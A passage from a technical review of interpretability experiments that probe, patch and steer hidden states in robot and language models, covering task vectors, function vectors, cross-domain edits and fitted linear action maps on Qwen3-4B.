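*STAGE* tested how much the behaviour of the robot model OpenVLA depends on the instruction by changing only the object named in it, while keeping the image and the robot's position fixed. A motion counted as changed if its difference from the original was larger than 95% of the differences that rewording alone produced. Naming a different object changed the motion in 6.8% of 600 cases. Since 5% of rewordings also pass this threshold by definition, OpenVLA hardly responded to the new target. Another robot model, Octo, changed its motion in 42.7% of cases.

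A linear probe could nevertheless read the target from OpenVLA's hidden states with 100% accuracy. It did equally well when the model received only the instruction, so it may just have picked up the object's name. In a harder version, the instruction described the target by its position relative to another object instead of naming it. The probe was again 100% accurate when the model received both the image and the instruction, but did much worse with the instruction alone. The hidden states therefore combined information from the image and the instruction.

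OpenVLA's weak response to the instruction limits what the patching experiment can show. Changing the instruction altered the motion in 8% of the 100 patched examples, and patching in the hidden state for the new target altered it in 7%. Even a perfect patch could only have reproduced the small effect of the new instruction.

The patch changed the robot's motion slightly, but not towards the intended motion. The average distance between the patched motion and the motion for the new target was 1.34, compared with 1.29 without the patch. Patching a model that responds more to instructions, such as Octo, would better test whether the target signal controls the motion.

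### Task progress and a stricter test of decoding

A robot's hidden states may also carry information about how much of a task remains. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, looked for this information in π0.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into motions. They defined progress as the fraction of time remaining, so it starts at 1 and falls to 0 when the robot completes the task.

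The researchers call a quantity weakly decodable if a linear probe can predict it on new data of the same kind as the training data, and strongly decodable if the same probe also gives the right value after they change the inputs on which the quantity depends. For example, if the robot is putting a pear on a plate and the instruction changes to "apple", the probe should no longer indicate progress. A quantity is steerable if editing the hidden state along the probe's direction makes the robot act as it would after a real change in that quantity.

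Their first probe, at layer 0, passed the weak test by explaining 95% of the variation in progress. But its output hardly changed when they swapped the object in the instruction, so it failed the strong test and was probably relying on the images alone.

Bhardwaj and colleagues then trained another probe at layer 10, and their training data included examples with swapped instructions, which they labelled as having made no progress. This probe responded to the instruction but explained only 33% of the variation in progress under the original instructions, which they count as strong decodability. The evidence is limited because, with this training data, the probe may have learned to detect a mismatch between the object and the instruction rather than progress on the new task.

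In a separate test, Bhardwaj and colleagues changed the fruit named in the instruction, but the robot still reached for the original fruit in all ten episodes. The layer-10 probe's output changes when the instruction changes, so even a strongly decodable signal need not match what the robot does.

For steering, they moved the hidden state by exactly the amount needed to change the probe's reading from $\tau$ to a new value $\tau'$:

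$$h' = h + \frac{\tau' - \tau}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

They made this edit at layer 0 to change progress by 0.2. Probes at later layers showed no change in progress, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from the later stage of the task. They conclude that progress is not steerable.

This conclusion is too broad. Bhardwaj and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that they tested one direction, layer and strength. The edit also used the layer-0 probe, which had failed the test with swapped instructions. Editing along the layer-10 direction would have been more informative. They could still use the probe's readings to detect when a robot had stopped making progress, for instance because of a blurred camera image. The detector separated normal runs from disrupted ones with an AUROC of 0.96, without training on any disrupted runs.

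### Possible reasons for the mixed results

The table compares the main edits.

| Study | Network | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | Recurrent game-playing network | Probe directions at chosen squares, repeated during play | Long route in 56% to 99% of levels |
| Okcu and colleagues | Language model that reasons in text | One direction, up to 12 tokens | No better than random |
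| Okcu and colleagues | The same model | Whole hidden states, up to 12 tokens | Donor's move in 20.8% of pairs |
| Walsh and Barkett | Language model that answers with two numbers | One direction, layer 18, last position | Median change of zero |
| *STAGE* | Robot model | Hidden state for a new target, layer 16 | Closer to the intended motion in 37% of cases |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | Robot model | Probe direction, layer 0 | No change in later readings of progress |

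The architecture may affect whether an edit works. The Sokoban network stores its plan square by square, so researchers know where to edit, while a language model has no such layout. But nobody has compared the same edit in both kinds of network. Edits have also worked in transformers, on Othello and tool calls, so the architecture alone can't explain the failures.

Repeating an edit may also help, because a network can undo a single edit, as Othello-GPT did in one example. Bush and colleagues repeated theirs at every step, and the researchers who steered tool calls before the reasoning began kept adding their vector while the model wrote. None of the studies here compared a single edit with a repeated one, so this explanation remains a conjecture for them. Walsh and Barkett propose trying layers 14 to 22, several layers at once and all token positions.

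The evidence that written reasoning can influence a decision is stronger. Okcu and colleagues showed that transplanted reasoning changes the model's choice, and turning reasoning off in Qwen3-4B roughly halved the share of tool calls that steering induced. A brief edit near the end may therefore have to outweigh a long text that still supports the original move. But this can't explain the failures with bets and robot motions, because those models wrote no reasoning.

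The results may also depend on whether the signal represents the agent's own action or a circumstance that might influence it. The Sokoban probes predict what the agent will do, and researchers built the successful tool-call directions from the model's own calls, whereas the gambling direction describes a circumstance. This distinction fits most of the results, with two exceptions. Okcu and colleagues used a direction associated with particular moves, and it failed. Edits to the model's representation of the Othello board, which is a circumstance, worked very well, although the legal moves in Othello depend entirely on the board.

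The best-supported explanation for why patching a new target into OpenVLA had so little effect is that the robots' behaviour hardly depended on the instruction. When the researchers changed the instruction itself, the motions stayed much the same. This doesn't explain the failure to steer π0.5's progress, since a robot has to act differently at different stages of a task. In that case, the probes no longer detected the edit after layer 0, so it may never have reached the part of the network that produces the motion.

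## Moving an edit into another prompt or domain

An edit that changes the output in one prompt may depend on details of that prompt. Suppose a patch from a text about a blue cup makes the model call a red cup blue. The patch may contain the blue cup's colour, or just "blue" as the next word to write. To find out which, a researcher can move the patch into a text that asks what colour results from mixing the cup's colour with yellow. The model should answer "green" if the patch contains the cup's colour, and "blue" if it contains only the next word.

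Transferring an edit to another prompt is a stricter test than changing an answer, because later layers have to combine the moved content with something new in that prompt. Researchers have tried moving both tasks, such as "give the opposite word", and states that a later operation has to update.

### Task vectors and function vectors

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", it answers "Yellow". In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) asked whether the model compresses such examples into a single hidden state. They added a dummy query, such as "Plum →", after the examples and saved a middle layer's hidden state at the last arrow. They then patched this state, the task vector, into a prompt containing only a new query and an arrow.

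Across 18 tasks and seven models, the patch preserved about 80–90% of the accuracy that the models reached when given examples. Without the examples or the patch, accuracy was 10–20%. The patched vector came from a run with a different query, so it can't have contained the new answer.

Hendel and colleagues also patched task vectors into prompts whose examples showed a different task. In one test, the prompt's examples put verbs into the past tense, while the vector came from examples that added "-ing". The model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time. For two other pairs of tasks, its output matched the vector's task 77% and 78% of the time. It is less clear how the vector forms, but *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes that it is a weighted sum of the examples.

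Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the task information to a few attention heads. They shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed a consistent task. Then, one head at a time, they replaced the head's output with its average output on correct prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer became. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of the average outputs of the most effective heads:

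$$v_t = \sum_{j \in \text{top heads}} \bar{a}_j^{\,t}$$

Ten of GPT-J's 448 heads were enough to build the vector. The table shows accuracy on six tasks when the researchers added the vector about a third of the way through the layers. It includes only queries that the model answers correctly when given ten examples.

| Model | Prompt | No vector | Function vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | Query alone | 5.5% | 57.5% |
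| GPT-J | Shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | Query alone | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | Shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never completes "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the opposite of x, but with the antonym vector it did so 67.7% of the time.

Some function vectors can be added and subtracted to produce a vector for a new task. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "capital of the first country in a list", subtracted the one for "copy the first item" and added the one for "copy the last item". With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the last country's capital with 60% accuracy, compared with 32% when the model had ten examples. The same method reached 6% for translating the last word into French, compared with 45% with examples.

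### Steering without a readable answer

Todd and colleagues tested whether the antonym vector works by making certain words more likely. They built a new vector that favoured the same 100 top words. It reached 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the original.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, compared steering with decoding on 12 tasks in six models. The decoder was the logit lens, which applies the model's own output weights to a hidden state from an earlier layer. With a 10% accuracy threshold for success, both methods succeeded in 58 of the 72 task-model combinations. Only steering succeeded in ten, and only the logit lens succeeded in three. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering produced the right capital city up to 88% of the time, while the logit lens ranked the answer among its top ten words at most 5.6% of the time. A small nonlinear probe, checked against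 a control task, could decode the answer in five of the ten combinations where only steering had succeeded.

This is weaker evidence against the usual order than it seems, because the decoders looked for the answer, such as "Paris", whereas the vector presumably encodes the task of naming a capital. Hendel and colleagues found that vectors for the same task cluster together, so the task itself is probably easy to decode.

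The scoring also favours steering. A steered response counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the first few tokens, but the logit lens had to give it as the very next token. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own next-token predictions. Even during steering, it rarely gave the capital at any layer, so the steered model may have written the capital a little later. On another task, giving a word's first letter, a response that just repeated the word would have passed.

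Nadaf found that a vector built with one wording of a task usually worked with seven other wordings. In base Llama, accuracy on antonyms was 73.8% with the original wording and 74.4% with the others. The largest drop, on translation into Spanish, was from 83.3% to 65.6%.

Larger changes of format make transfer harder. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that function vectors for the same concept are almost orthogonal when one comes from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. They also built "concept vectors" from attention heads whose outputs were similar for the same concept across formats. The top five heads for concept vectors and the top five for function vectors did not overlap in any of the four models.

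In one test, the prompt for Llama 3.1 70B contained examples of English antonyms, then English-to-French translations, then the query "salty". The table shows which token's probability each antonym vector raised the most, and by how many percentage points.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| Open-ended, French | "su", as in "sucré" (+31) | "sweet" (+54) |
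| Multiple choice | opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vectors encoded the format as well as the concept. Concept vectors were more consistent, but their effects were generally smaller, and they did little in prompts without examples. Researchers who claim that a vector transfers should therefore specify which changes of context it still worked under.

### Heads that repair one prompt but do not transfer

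Todd and colleagues selected heads by the effect their outputs had in a different prompt. Many studies instead select heads whose removal damages the behaviour. Quirke tested whether heads selected by removal also carry a computation that works elsewhere, using 7–8 billion parameter versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral. The prompts covered five families of computation: arithmetic, number comparison, digit properties, dates and clock times.

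Quirke selected heads whose removal damaged one family more than the rest. Probes on these heads' outputs identified the family with 76–93% accuracy. He then tested repair separately at the prompt's tokens and at the answer's tokens, and tested transfer with prompts that required a different computation.

Clock times in Qwen looked promising. Removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 for clock times, and by at most 0.486 for any other family. Restoring the leading head at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired only 6%. The head therefore seems to act while the model reads the question, which is when one would expect a signal for "add".

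However, the head's output did not transfer addition. In the earlier example of donor controls, which used the same head, another subtraction prompt raised the donor's answer even more than an addition prompt did. Impossible answers also became more likely. Restoring a head's own output can repair a prompt because it brings back everything later layers normally receive from that head, including information about format and context.

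Other heads transferred even less:

| Model and family | Damage repaired at the prompt's tokens | Change in log-probability of the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 0.82 | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
| Llama, digits | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 0.95 | −0.21 |
| Mistral, dates | 1.02 | +0.001 |

Quirke ran the full transfer test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and family and found no clean transfer of a computation.

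The positive control described earlier does not show that the method could have detected a successful transfer here. In that control, a function vector worked in Qwen's open prompts but not against an explicit opposite instruction. The head transfers had to override an instruction, which is harder than adding missing information ("writing", in Quirke's terms).

A two-layer transformer trained to add and subtract modulo 10, keeping only the last digit, served as a positive control for overriding. In one of three training runs, the network stored the requested operation compactly in the residual stream. Editing this signal raised the rate of answers that followed the new operation from 0.04 to 0.94, while the strongest control edit reached 0.33. The other two runs did not form a strong signal of this kind, so they don't test whether the method works.

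This control involved a residual-stream direction in a tiny network, while the failed transfers moved attention-head outputs in large models. Those transfers could have missed a computation spread over many heads or stored in an MLP. Quirke also tried a residual-stream direction in Qwen on problems such as $(a + b) \times c$, to make the model subtract inside the brackets instead of adding, or the reverse. None of 32 answers in either direction matched the new operation, which makes a true success rate above about 11% unlikely. But that layer had no positive control either.

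The conflicting-examples test by Hendel and colleagues shows that an edit can override a task in an ordinary language model. Two conditions made the override easier. The patch replaced the whole hidden state at the last token, which removed the competing task there, and the prompt conveyed that task only through examples.

### From numbers to letters

Shan moved an operation between domains in Qwen2.5-7B. The domains included the numbers 0 to 15 and the letters a to p, both of which wrap around at the end. The model's hidden state for "previous number before 3" differs from its state for "next number after 3". Shan took this difference,

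$$\Delta(3) = h(\text{previous}, 3) - h(\text{next}, 3)$$

and added it to the hidden state for "next letter after i". Without the edit, the model should answer "j". If the difference carries the change of operation, probability should move from "j" to "h".

The design numbers the letters from a = 0 and shifts every number by five, so it pairs 3 with i, the letter at position 8. The shift helps to rule out copying. The number before 3 is 2, which corresponds to c without the shift, so an edit that carried the donor's answer would favour "c" rather than "h", the letter before i.

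For every starting state, Shan also ran the wrong-operation, random and do-nothing controls described earlier. The full experiment had 36 candidates, one for each combination of two prompt wordings, three pairs of domains (binary strings were the third domain) and six ordered pairs of operations. The third operation was a mirror that turns 0 into 15, 1 into 14 and so on.

Only one candidate edit passed on both data sets. It changed "next" to "previous", was transferred between numbers and letters, and used the more detailed wording. Its recovery was about twice that of the wrong-operation control. Its advantage over that control was 0.37 in one direction between the domains and 0.16 in the other.

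Most of the 36 candidates never reached the transfer test, because a candidate qualified only if Qwen could reliably perform both operations in both domains. On the first data set, twelve qualified and five passed. On the second, six qualified and three passed. The one success out of 36 is therefore good evidence that one operation contrast transfers, but weak evidence that the others don't.

It is less clear what the difference contains. The two source prompts request different operations, so the edit may change which instruction the model follows, much as a function vector does. The model would then compute the letter in its usual way. The edit would still carry portable content, but this wouldn't show that the model uses the same mechanism to step forwards and backwards through numbers and letters.

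### Editing a state that the model goes on to update

If an edit changes the state of a container, the model should apply the next filling or mixing to the new state. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, built a task where they could check this exactly. The model follows a walk among eight states. Each state combines a position on a two-by-two grid, which can be found by counting the moves, with a hidden bit that depends on their order.

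The moves form a group, meaning any two combine into a single move and every move has an inverse. Shih and colleagues used two groups, Q8 and D8, which update the hidden bit by different rules. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write the state after every move. They then edited the hidden state at the token that reports the bit, so that it represented the opposite value, and left the written text unchanged.

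The test used only cases where the original and edited states lead to different next bits, so a model unaffected by the edit would score close to zero.

| Test | Q8 | D8 |
|---|---|---|
| Next bit follows the edited state | 80% | 91% |
| The same, after a random edit | about 2% | about 2% |
| Next bit follows the recipient's move when the donor's own next bit conflicts | 80% | 90% |

When the researchers kept the edited state but changed the next move, the model's output changed to match. This is strong evidence that the edit supplied a state rather than an answer. The main results also held in Mistral-7B, but Qwen models that had not been trained to write the intermediate states stayed at chance, so ordinary language models may not keep such an editable state.

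Shih and colleagues then tested whether function vectors also work by recreating a state that the network reaches on its own. They applied each edit to prompts with shuffled examples and compared it with a reference edit. The reference patched in the last token's natural states from matching correct prompts, at the chosen layer and every later layer. A score of 1 means the edit raised the target answer's margin as much as the reference did.

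| Edit at one layer | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish translation |
|---|---|---|
| Natural state from the correct prompt | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

At their usual strength, the vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Qwen, three other meaningful directions of the same length worked slightly better than the task's own vector, though a random direction worked less well. In Llama, only the task's own vector had a large effect.

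These vectors did not recreate the natural state at the layer where the researchers added them. Whether a natural state at a single layer is enough, however, depends on the layer. Shih and colleagues chose early layers where adding a vector worked well, and the small natural change there may mean that the task information had not yet formed. Hendel and colleagues chose the layer where patching worked best, and a natural state at that layer was enough even against conflicting examples.

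### Comparing states by what happens next

Two hidden states can lead to the same answer now but different answers later. For example, two simulated programs may both hold the value 5 but respond differently to the next command. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (Ma, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares hidden states by how the model responds to operations chosen after the states have formed. A state's signature is the set of the model's output distributions for all the operations, and two states count as equivalent if their signatures are close.

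Ma and colleagues used this to test whether different operations read the same internal code. They fitted four compressed descriptions of the hidden state: one code shared by all operations, a separate code for each operation, a mixture of the two, and a code spread over many parts. Among the descriptions that were accurate enough, they chose the one that needed the least information to predict the signatures.

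The method was first tested on 16 small transformers built with known architectures, and it identified 14 correctly. It wrongly detected a shared code in one of the 12 networks that lacked one. This false-positive rate of 8.3% is above the acceptable limit of 5%, though 12 networks are too few to estimate the rate well.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B, all four descriptions predicted the signatures about equally well, but the shared code gave the shortest one. In the main transplant test, moving the shared code from a donor to a recipient produced the intended change 91% of the time, compared with 72% for the separate codes.

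Transplants between different kinds of problem, such as from relations to programs, are harder to judge. The score averages the success rate with two measures of how little else the edit disturbs. Donors of the same kind scored 0.88, donors of another kind 0.78, and random donors 0.53. But an edit that did nothing could score 0.67, so 0.78 is weaker evidence of success than it looks.

### When an edit is portable

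Edits transfer more easily when the donor and recipient prompts have similar formats and the recipient doesn't already determine what the edit supplies. The second condition isn't necessary, since task vectors can override conflicting examples, and the tool-call directions that carried over to unseen tools also reversed choices the model would otherwise have made. An attention head's importance in the donor prompt is a poor guide to whether its output will transfer.

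The best evidence of portable content is a result that depends on the recipient's own input, because a stored answer would not change with that input. For example, a task vector taken from a "Plum" prompt helps the model answer a query about corn, and an edited bit leads to a different next bit when the next move changes.

Most of these experiments moved information about which task to perform. The group walks are the clearest test of a state that changes with actions in the world, and there the edit worked only in models that had learned to write the state down. Even then, the experiment relied on the model to carry out each update and was not designed to describe the update itself.

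## Fitting a map for each action and testing it on unseen starting states

When Shih and colleagues edited a hidden bit, the model applied the next move itself, so their experiment showed that an update took place but gave no formula for it. An action map is a proposed formula that predicts the hidden state after a world action, such as "fill with blue", as $A(h) = Wh + b$, where $h$ is the hidden state before the action. $W$ and $b$ are the same for every container, so the map can work on new containers only if the action changes their hidden states in the same way.

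To fit the map, a researcher runs the network on a text about a container before the filling and saves the hidden state $h_i$. The researcher then runs it on the matching text that includes the filling and saves $h'_i$. With many such pairs, a standard method is to choose the $W$ and $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert W h_i + b - h'_i \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The first term adds up the squared distances between the predictions and the real later states. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the map to memorise individual pairs, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Yang also tried maps that could use only 1, 4, 16 or 64 independent directions.

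### Linear maps for factual relations

The idea came from research on how models recall facts. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues fitted one affine map for each of 47 relations, such as "plays the instrument". That relation's map takes a middle-layer hidden state at the name "Miles Davis" and predicts the final hidden state, from which the model outputs "trumpet".

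They measured how much each number in the final state changes when each number in the name's hidden state changes slightly. These slopes form a matrix, the Jacobian, which they averaged over eight examples to get $W$, instead of fitting the map by regression. They then tested the map on new names and counted how often its top word matched the model's.

The maps matched GPT-J's answers more than 60% of the time for almost half of the relations. Adding a constant shift, or leaving the hidden state unchanged, worked less well. For some relations, no linear method worked. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no map matched its answer for more than 6% of them.

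Later work suggests that a good relation map may not represent the relation itself. Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, applied each relation's map to the subjects of every other relation. Several mismatched pairs scored above 70%, and the researchers concluded that the maps extract broad properties, such as "country of X", that many relations share. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, predicted a map's success without using the relation. They measured how highly a readout based on the neutral prompt "X is known for" ranked the model's own answer for the relation, whether or not that answer was correct. Across 28 relations, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the maps' success, which ranged from 7.5% for people's fathers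 to 87.5% for capital cities.

An action map has a harder task than these maps. The colour of a container can't come from the model's stored knowledge, because the text has only just changed it. The map's output must also be a hidden state of the same kind as its input, since another action may follow.

### Measuring the error

Yang scores a prediction by its distance from the network's own later state, divided by the distance that state moved:

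$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert A(h) - h' \rVert}{\lVert h' - h \rVert}$$

Suppose an action takes the hidden state from (1, 0) to (1, 2), and the map predicts (1.5, 1.5). The prediction is off by (0.5, −0.5), a distance of about 0.71. The state moved a distance of 2, so the relative error is 0.71/2, or about 0.35. A map that predicts no change is off by 2, so its relative error is exactly 1. The relative error can exceed 1 if a map moves the state the wrong way or much too far.

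The division matters because an action may change only a small part of a hidden state. In *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions*, Shlomi, Levy and colleagues (2026) turned a text description of each state of a planning problem into a vector. With one of their encoders, the vectors before and after an action had a cosine similarity of 0.997 to 0.999, so a map that left the vector unchanged would score almost perfectly on that measure.

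The choice of target matters too. An and Du (2026), in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model*, trained an operator for each modifier, such as "twice" in "jump twice", using the average of the vectors for "jump" and "twice" as the target. An operator that receives both vectors, as in their training method, can match this target in any network by averaging them, so a low error is weak evidence of how the network combines the words. Yang's target is the hidden state that the network computes when it processes text about the action, and no fixed formula gives that state in advance.

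A good score also depends on how much the test cases differ from the training cases. Shlomi and colleagues trained a small nonlinear network to predict the next state's vector, then checked whether the true next state was among its top five predictions out of 128.

| Test cases | True state in top five |
|---|---|
| New transitions in familiar problems | 99.7% |
| New problems of a familiar type | 54.6% |
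| A new type of problem, after training on one other type | 6.6% |
| Guessing | 3.9% |

The wrong candidates were also harder to rule out for new problems, which accounts for part of the first drop. Even so, a researcher who tested only on familiar problems would have greatly overestimated how reusable the learned rule was.

### A near miss at layer 28

Yang fitted maps for five actions on Qwen3-4B: emptying a container and filling it with red, blue, green or yellow. For each action, 500 pairs came from the training containers (A to D), 100 from the validation container (E) and 200 from the held-out containers (F and G). All the hidden states came from the last token of the prompt. All three sets used the same two sentence templates, so the test covered new containers but not new templates.

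Yang repeated the experiment on three generated datasets, giving 15 combinations of action and dataset. A combination passed if its average error was below 0.50. An error of 0.50 means the prediction missed by half the distance the state actually moved.

The main test used layer 28 because it was the earliest sampled layer where a probe could read the container's state and an edit could change the answer.

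| Method at layer 28 | Mean error on containers F and G |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 |
| Constant shift | 0.917 |
| Separate affine map for each starting state | 0.569 |
| Kernel regression (nonlinear) | 0.520 |
| One affine map per action | 0.519 |

The constant shift was hardly better than doing nothing. This fits the earlier toy example, where the arrow towards blue depended on the starting colour. The affine map removed almost half of the error but passed in only 4 of the 15 cells, so Yang recorded the hypothesis as "not supported".

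That verdict depends heavily on the gate. No cell would have passed at 0.40, and all 15 would have passed at 0.58. Yang set the gate beforehand, which ruled out choosing one to flatter the results, but 0.50 is still not a natural boundary. The error of 0.519 is more informative than the verdict because it shows that the maps capture a substantial regularity in how filling changes the hidden state but miss much of the change.

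To check whether each container needs its own map, Yang fitted maps for individual containers and measured how much their parameters differed. Across the three datasets, the typical distance was 0.027 to 0.028 between two containers' maps for the same action, and 0.029 to 0.030 between maps for different actions on the same container. The maps therefore depend slightly more on the action than on the container. Fitting within a single container reduced the error only modestly, so differences between containers probably explain just part of the shortfall.

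### Better maps in early layers, causal effects in late ones

Yang then fitted maps at three more layers and edited the hidden state at all four. Each edit replaced the last token's hidden state with one from a run where the container was in a different state. The control was a matched edit towards a wrong state.

The causal effect in the table is the difference between the two edits' effects on how strongly the model preferred the target answer to its original answer. Yang measured the effect in logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. Each range covers the three datasets, with 160 prompt pairs per dataset.

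| Layer | Mean map error | Causal effect (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.299 | 0.000 on average |
| 16 | 0.347 | 0.002 on average |
| 28 | 0.519 | 2.07 to 2.51 |
| 36 | 0.549 | 4.28 to 4.57 |

At layers 4 and 16, the maps passed in all 15 cells, but the edits had no detectable effect on the answer. At layer 28, the odds of the target answer were about ten times higher after the real edit than after the wrong-state edit, and at layer 36 they were about 80 times higher.

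The position of the edit may explain much of this pattern. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied texts in which objects move in and out of numbered boxes in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*. They found that CodeLlama-13B retrieves a box's contents through attention heads that act at the last token in the middle and later layers. If Qwen works similarly, replacing the last token's hidden state at layer 4 changes little because later layers can still fetch the colour from the unedited earlier tokens. The missing effect would then show only that the answer doesn't depend on the last token's hidden state at layer 4. A large effect at layer 36, the last layer, is expected, as with other swaps of a whole hidden state just before the answer.

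The results still show that a regular map and a causal effect need separate tests. A good fit at layer 4 did not predict that editing that layer would matter, and the strong effect of editing layer 36 did not predict a good fit there. This supports Yang's choice of two branches over a ladder.

The evidence for the split is stronger in the early layers than in the late ones. Layers 4 and 16 have no causal effect, regardless of the gate. Layer 28 would have passed both the one-step test and the causal test with a gate of 0.58, although chains of its maps failed by a wider margin.

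The two kinds of evidence can also agree. Hernandez and colleagues ran their relation maps backwards to calculate edits, such as one that would make the model say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. With the layer and other settings that gave the best edits, the success of the edits had a correlation of 0.84, across relations, with how well the maps predicted the model's answers. The correlation was much weaker with the settings that gave the best predictions.

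### Why the maps may fit so well at layer 4

The low error at layer 4 may have little to do with containers. Yang leaves two explanations open.

*Few dimensions.* If hidden states differ from one another mostly along a single direction, a map has little to get right. Yang measured this with the participation ratio,

$$\frac{(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2 + \dots)^2}{\lambda_1^2 + \lambda_2^2 + \dots}$$

where each $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one of a set of directions at right angles. If two directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is 2. If one direction has all the variance, it is 1. The ratio was 1.06 at layer 4 and 1.09 at layer 16, compared with 1.82 at layer 28 and 2.26 at layer 36. A ratio of 1.06 means that about 97% of the variance lies along one direction.

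An extreme case shows how a low map error can mislead. Yang trained transformers from scratch to follow moves on an 11 × 11 grid. Before training, one of these networks barely distinguished the squares, and a probe identified the right square only 3.3% of the time, yet the map error was just 0.091. Training raised the probe's accuracy to 89.5% and the map error to 0.813. For this network, Yang divided the error by the overall spread of the target states rather than by the distance moved, which makes the error look small when all the states are nearly alike. A low error at layer 4 of Qwen needs the same caution, even though Qwen is a trained network.

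Yang also checked whether the smaller vectors in early layers explained the result. The average hidden state has a length of 12 at layer 4 and 159 at layer 28, but rescaling each layer left the errors almost unchanged, as expected, because multiplying every vector by the same number changes the numerator and denominator of the error equally.

The map may track the last words of the text instead of the container. As described earlier, the probe at layer 4 did poorly when the last state word was misleading, which is a reason to suspect this but not proof. Yang therefore inserted neutral text before the final question. The mean error rose from 0.299 with no extra text to 0.392 with 16 tokens and 0.434 with 64. At 64 tokens, none of the three datasets passed for all five actions.

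A map that depended on recent words would get worse in this way, but so might a map of the container's state, if layer 4 had not yet carried that state across the gap. In another check, Yang replaced the hidden state with the average of the last 16 tokens' input vectors, which the model assigns before any layer has run. Maps fitted to these averages did not pass for all five actions in any dataset. A simple average of recent words therefore doesn't reproduce the result. But layer 4 also reflects word order, which an average ignores, so wording remains a possible explanation.

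### Would the test find a map that exists?

A failed test is informative only if it could have succeeded. Yang therefore built artificial hidden states for which the correct maps are known.

The states represent the 120 possible orders of five objects, and each of the ten actions swaps two objects. Yang wrote each order as a 5 × 5 grid of zeros and ones, with a single 1 in every row and column. Swapping two objects exchanges two lines of the grid, which is a matrix multiplication, so an exact linear map exists for every action. Yang then added seven numbers representing irrelevant context, which the actions don't change, and rotated everything into a 64-dimensional space so that no single entry had an obvious meaning.

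The maps were fitted on 80 of the orders and tested on the other 40, also with new context. The error was about 0.00000003, which is zero apart from rounding. Adding random noise to the target states raised the error gradually. With noise 80% as large as the signal, it was only 0.153.

Random noise is a mild test, because the fitting averages much of it away. Yang also distorted the states in more systematic ways:

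| Change to the states | Median map error at full strength |
|---|---|
| Fit on orders that take an even number of swaps, test on the rest | Passed |
| Bend the whole space smoothly | 0.012 |
| Rotate the coordinates of the held-out states only | 0.814 |

With the rotated coordinates, a decoder still identified every order correctly. Decoding can therefore be perfect even when the map's predictions are far from the real state.

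An exact rule for every swap still existed in the rotated states, but a single map fitted in the old coordinates could no longer describe it. A single map would fail in a similar way if Qwen stored the colour of containers A to D along one direction and the colour of F and G along a slightly different one. Qwen's error of 0.519 could therefore mean that it has no common rule, or that it has one whose coordinates vary between containers.

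Yang applied the two strongest distortions, bending and rotation, to 30 test cases and expected the procedure to register a failure in at least 24. It did so in 23. A single affine map was the wrong description in all 30 cases, yet seven still passed, which matters more than missing the target by one. Bending barely affected the map error, so a pass does not prove that the true rule is affine. The two distortions also do not represent all the ways a real network might depart from a simple map. For these reasons, Yang describes the calibration as limited.

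The control was also easier than the task on Qwen. The artificial states vary in only 23 dimensions and have hundreds of fitting examples per action, while Qwen's hidden states have 2,560 dimensions and 500 examples. Near-zero error on the control shows that the code and scoring work, but not that 500 pairs are enough to find a map in a real model. The passes at layers 4 and 16 with the same number of pairs are some reassurance, but the states at those layers vary in fewer directions. A better control would plant a known map in 2,560 dimensions and fit it with 500 pairs.

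Yang also tested real networks on the same problem by training six transformers to give the final order after a series of swaps. All six learned the task, but by the end of training the test found no affine maps that worked on held-out orders at the place it examined. The average errors were 1.08 for the three medium-sized networks and 1.00 for the three large ones.

### What the failure at layer 28 leaves open

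The result is evidence against the claim that one affine map per action, fitted on four containers, predicts the last token's hidden state at layer 28 to within half the distance that state moves. Some simple fixes are also less likely to work, since neither kernel regression nor a separate map for each starting state did better. The result covers one model and four of its layers, in a task where each new filling overwrites the last.

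Other nonlinear maps might still succeed, but a more flexible map needs a stricter test. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) examined maps that match a network's hidden states to the steps of a proposed algorithm. Sufficiently complex maps achieved a near-perfect match in every network, including networks that couldn't do the task. A good fit from a nonlinear action map would therefore be weak evidence unless the map also worked on held-out containers.

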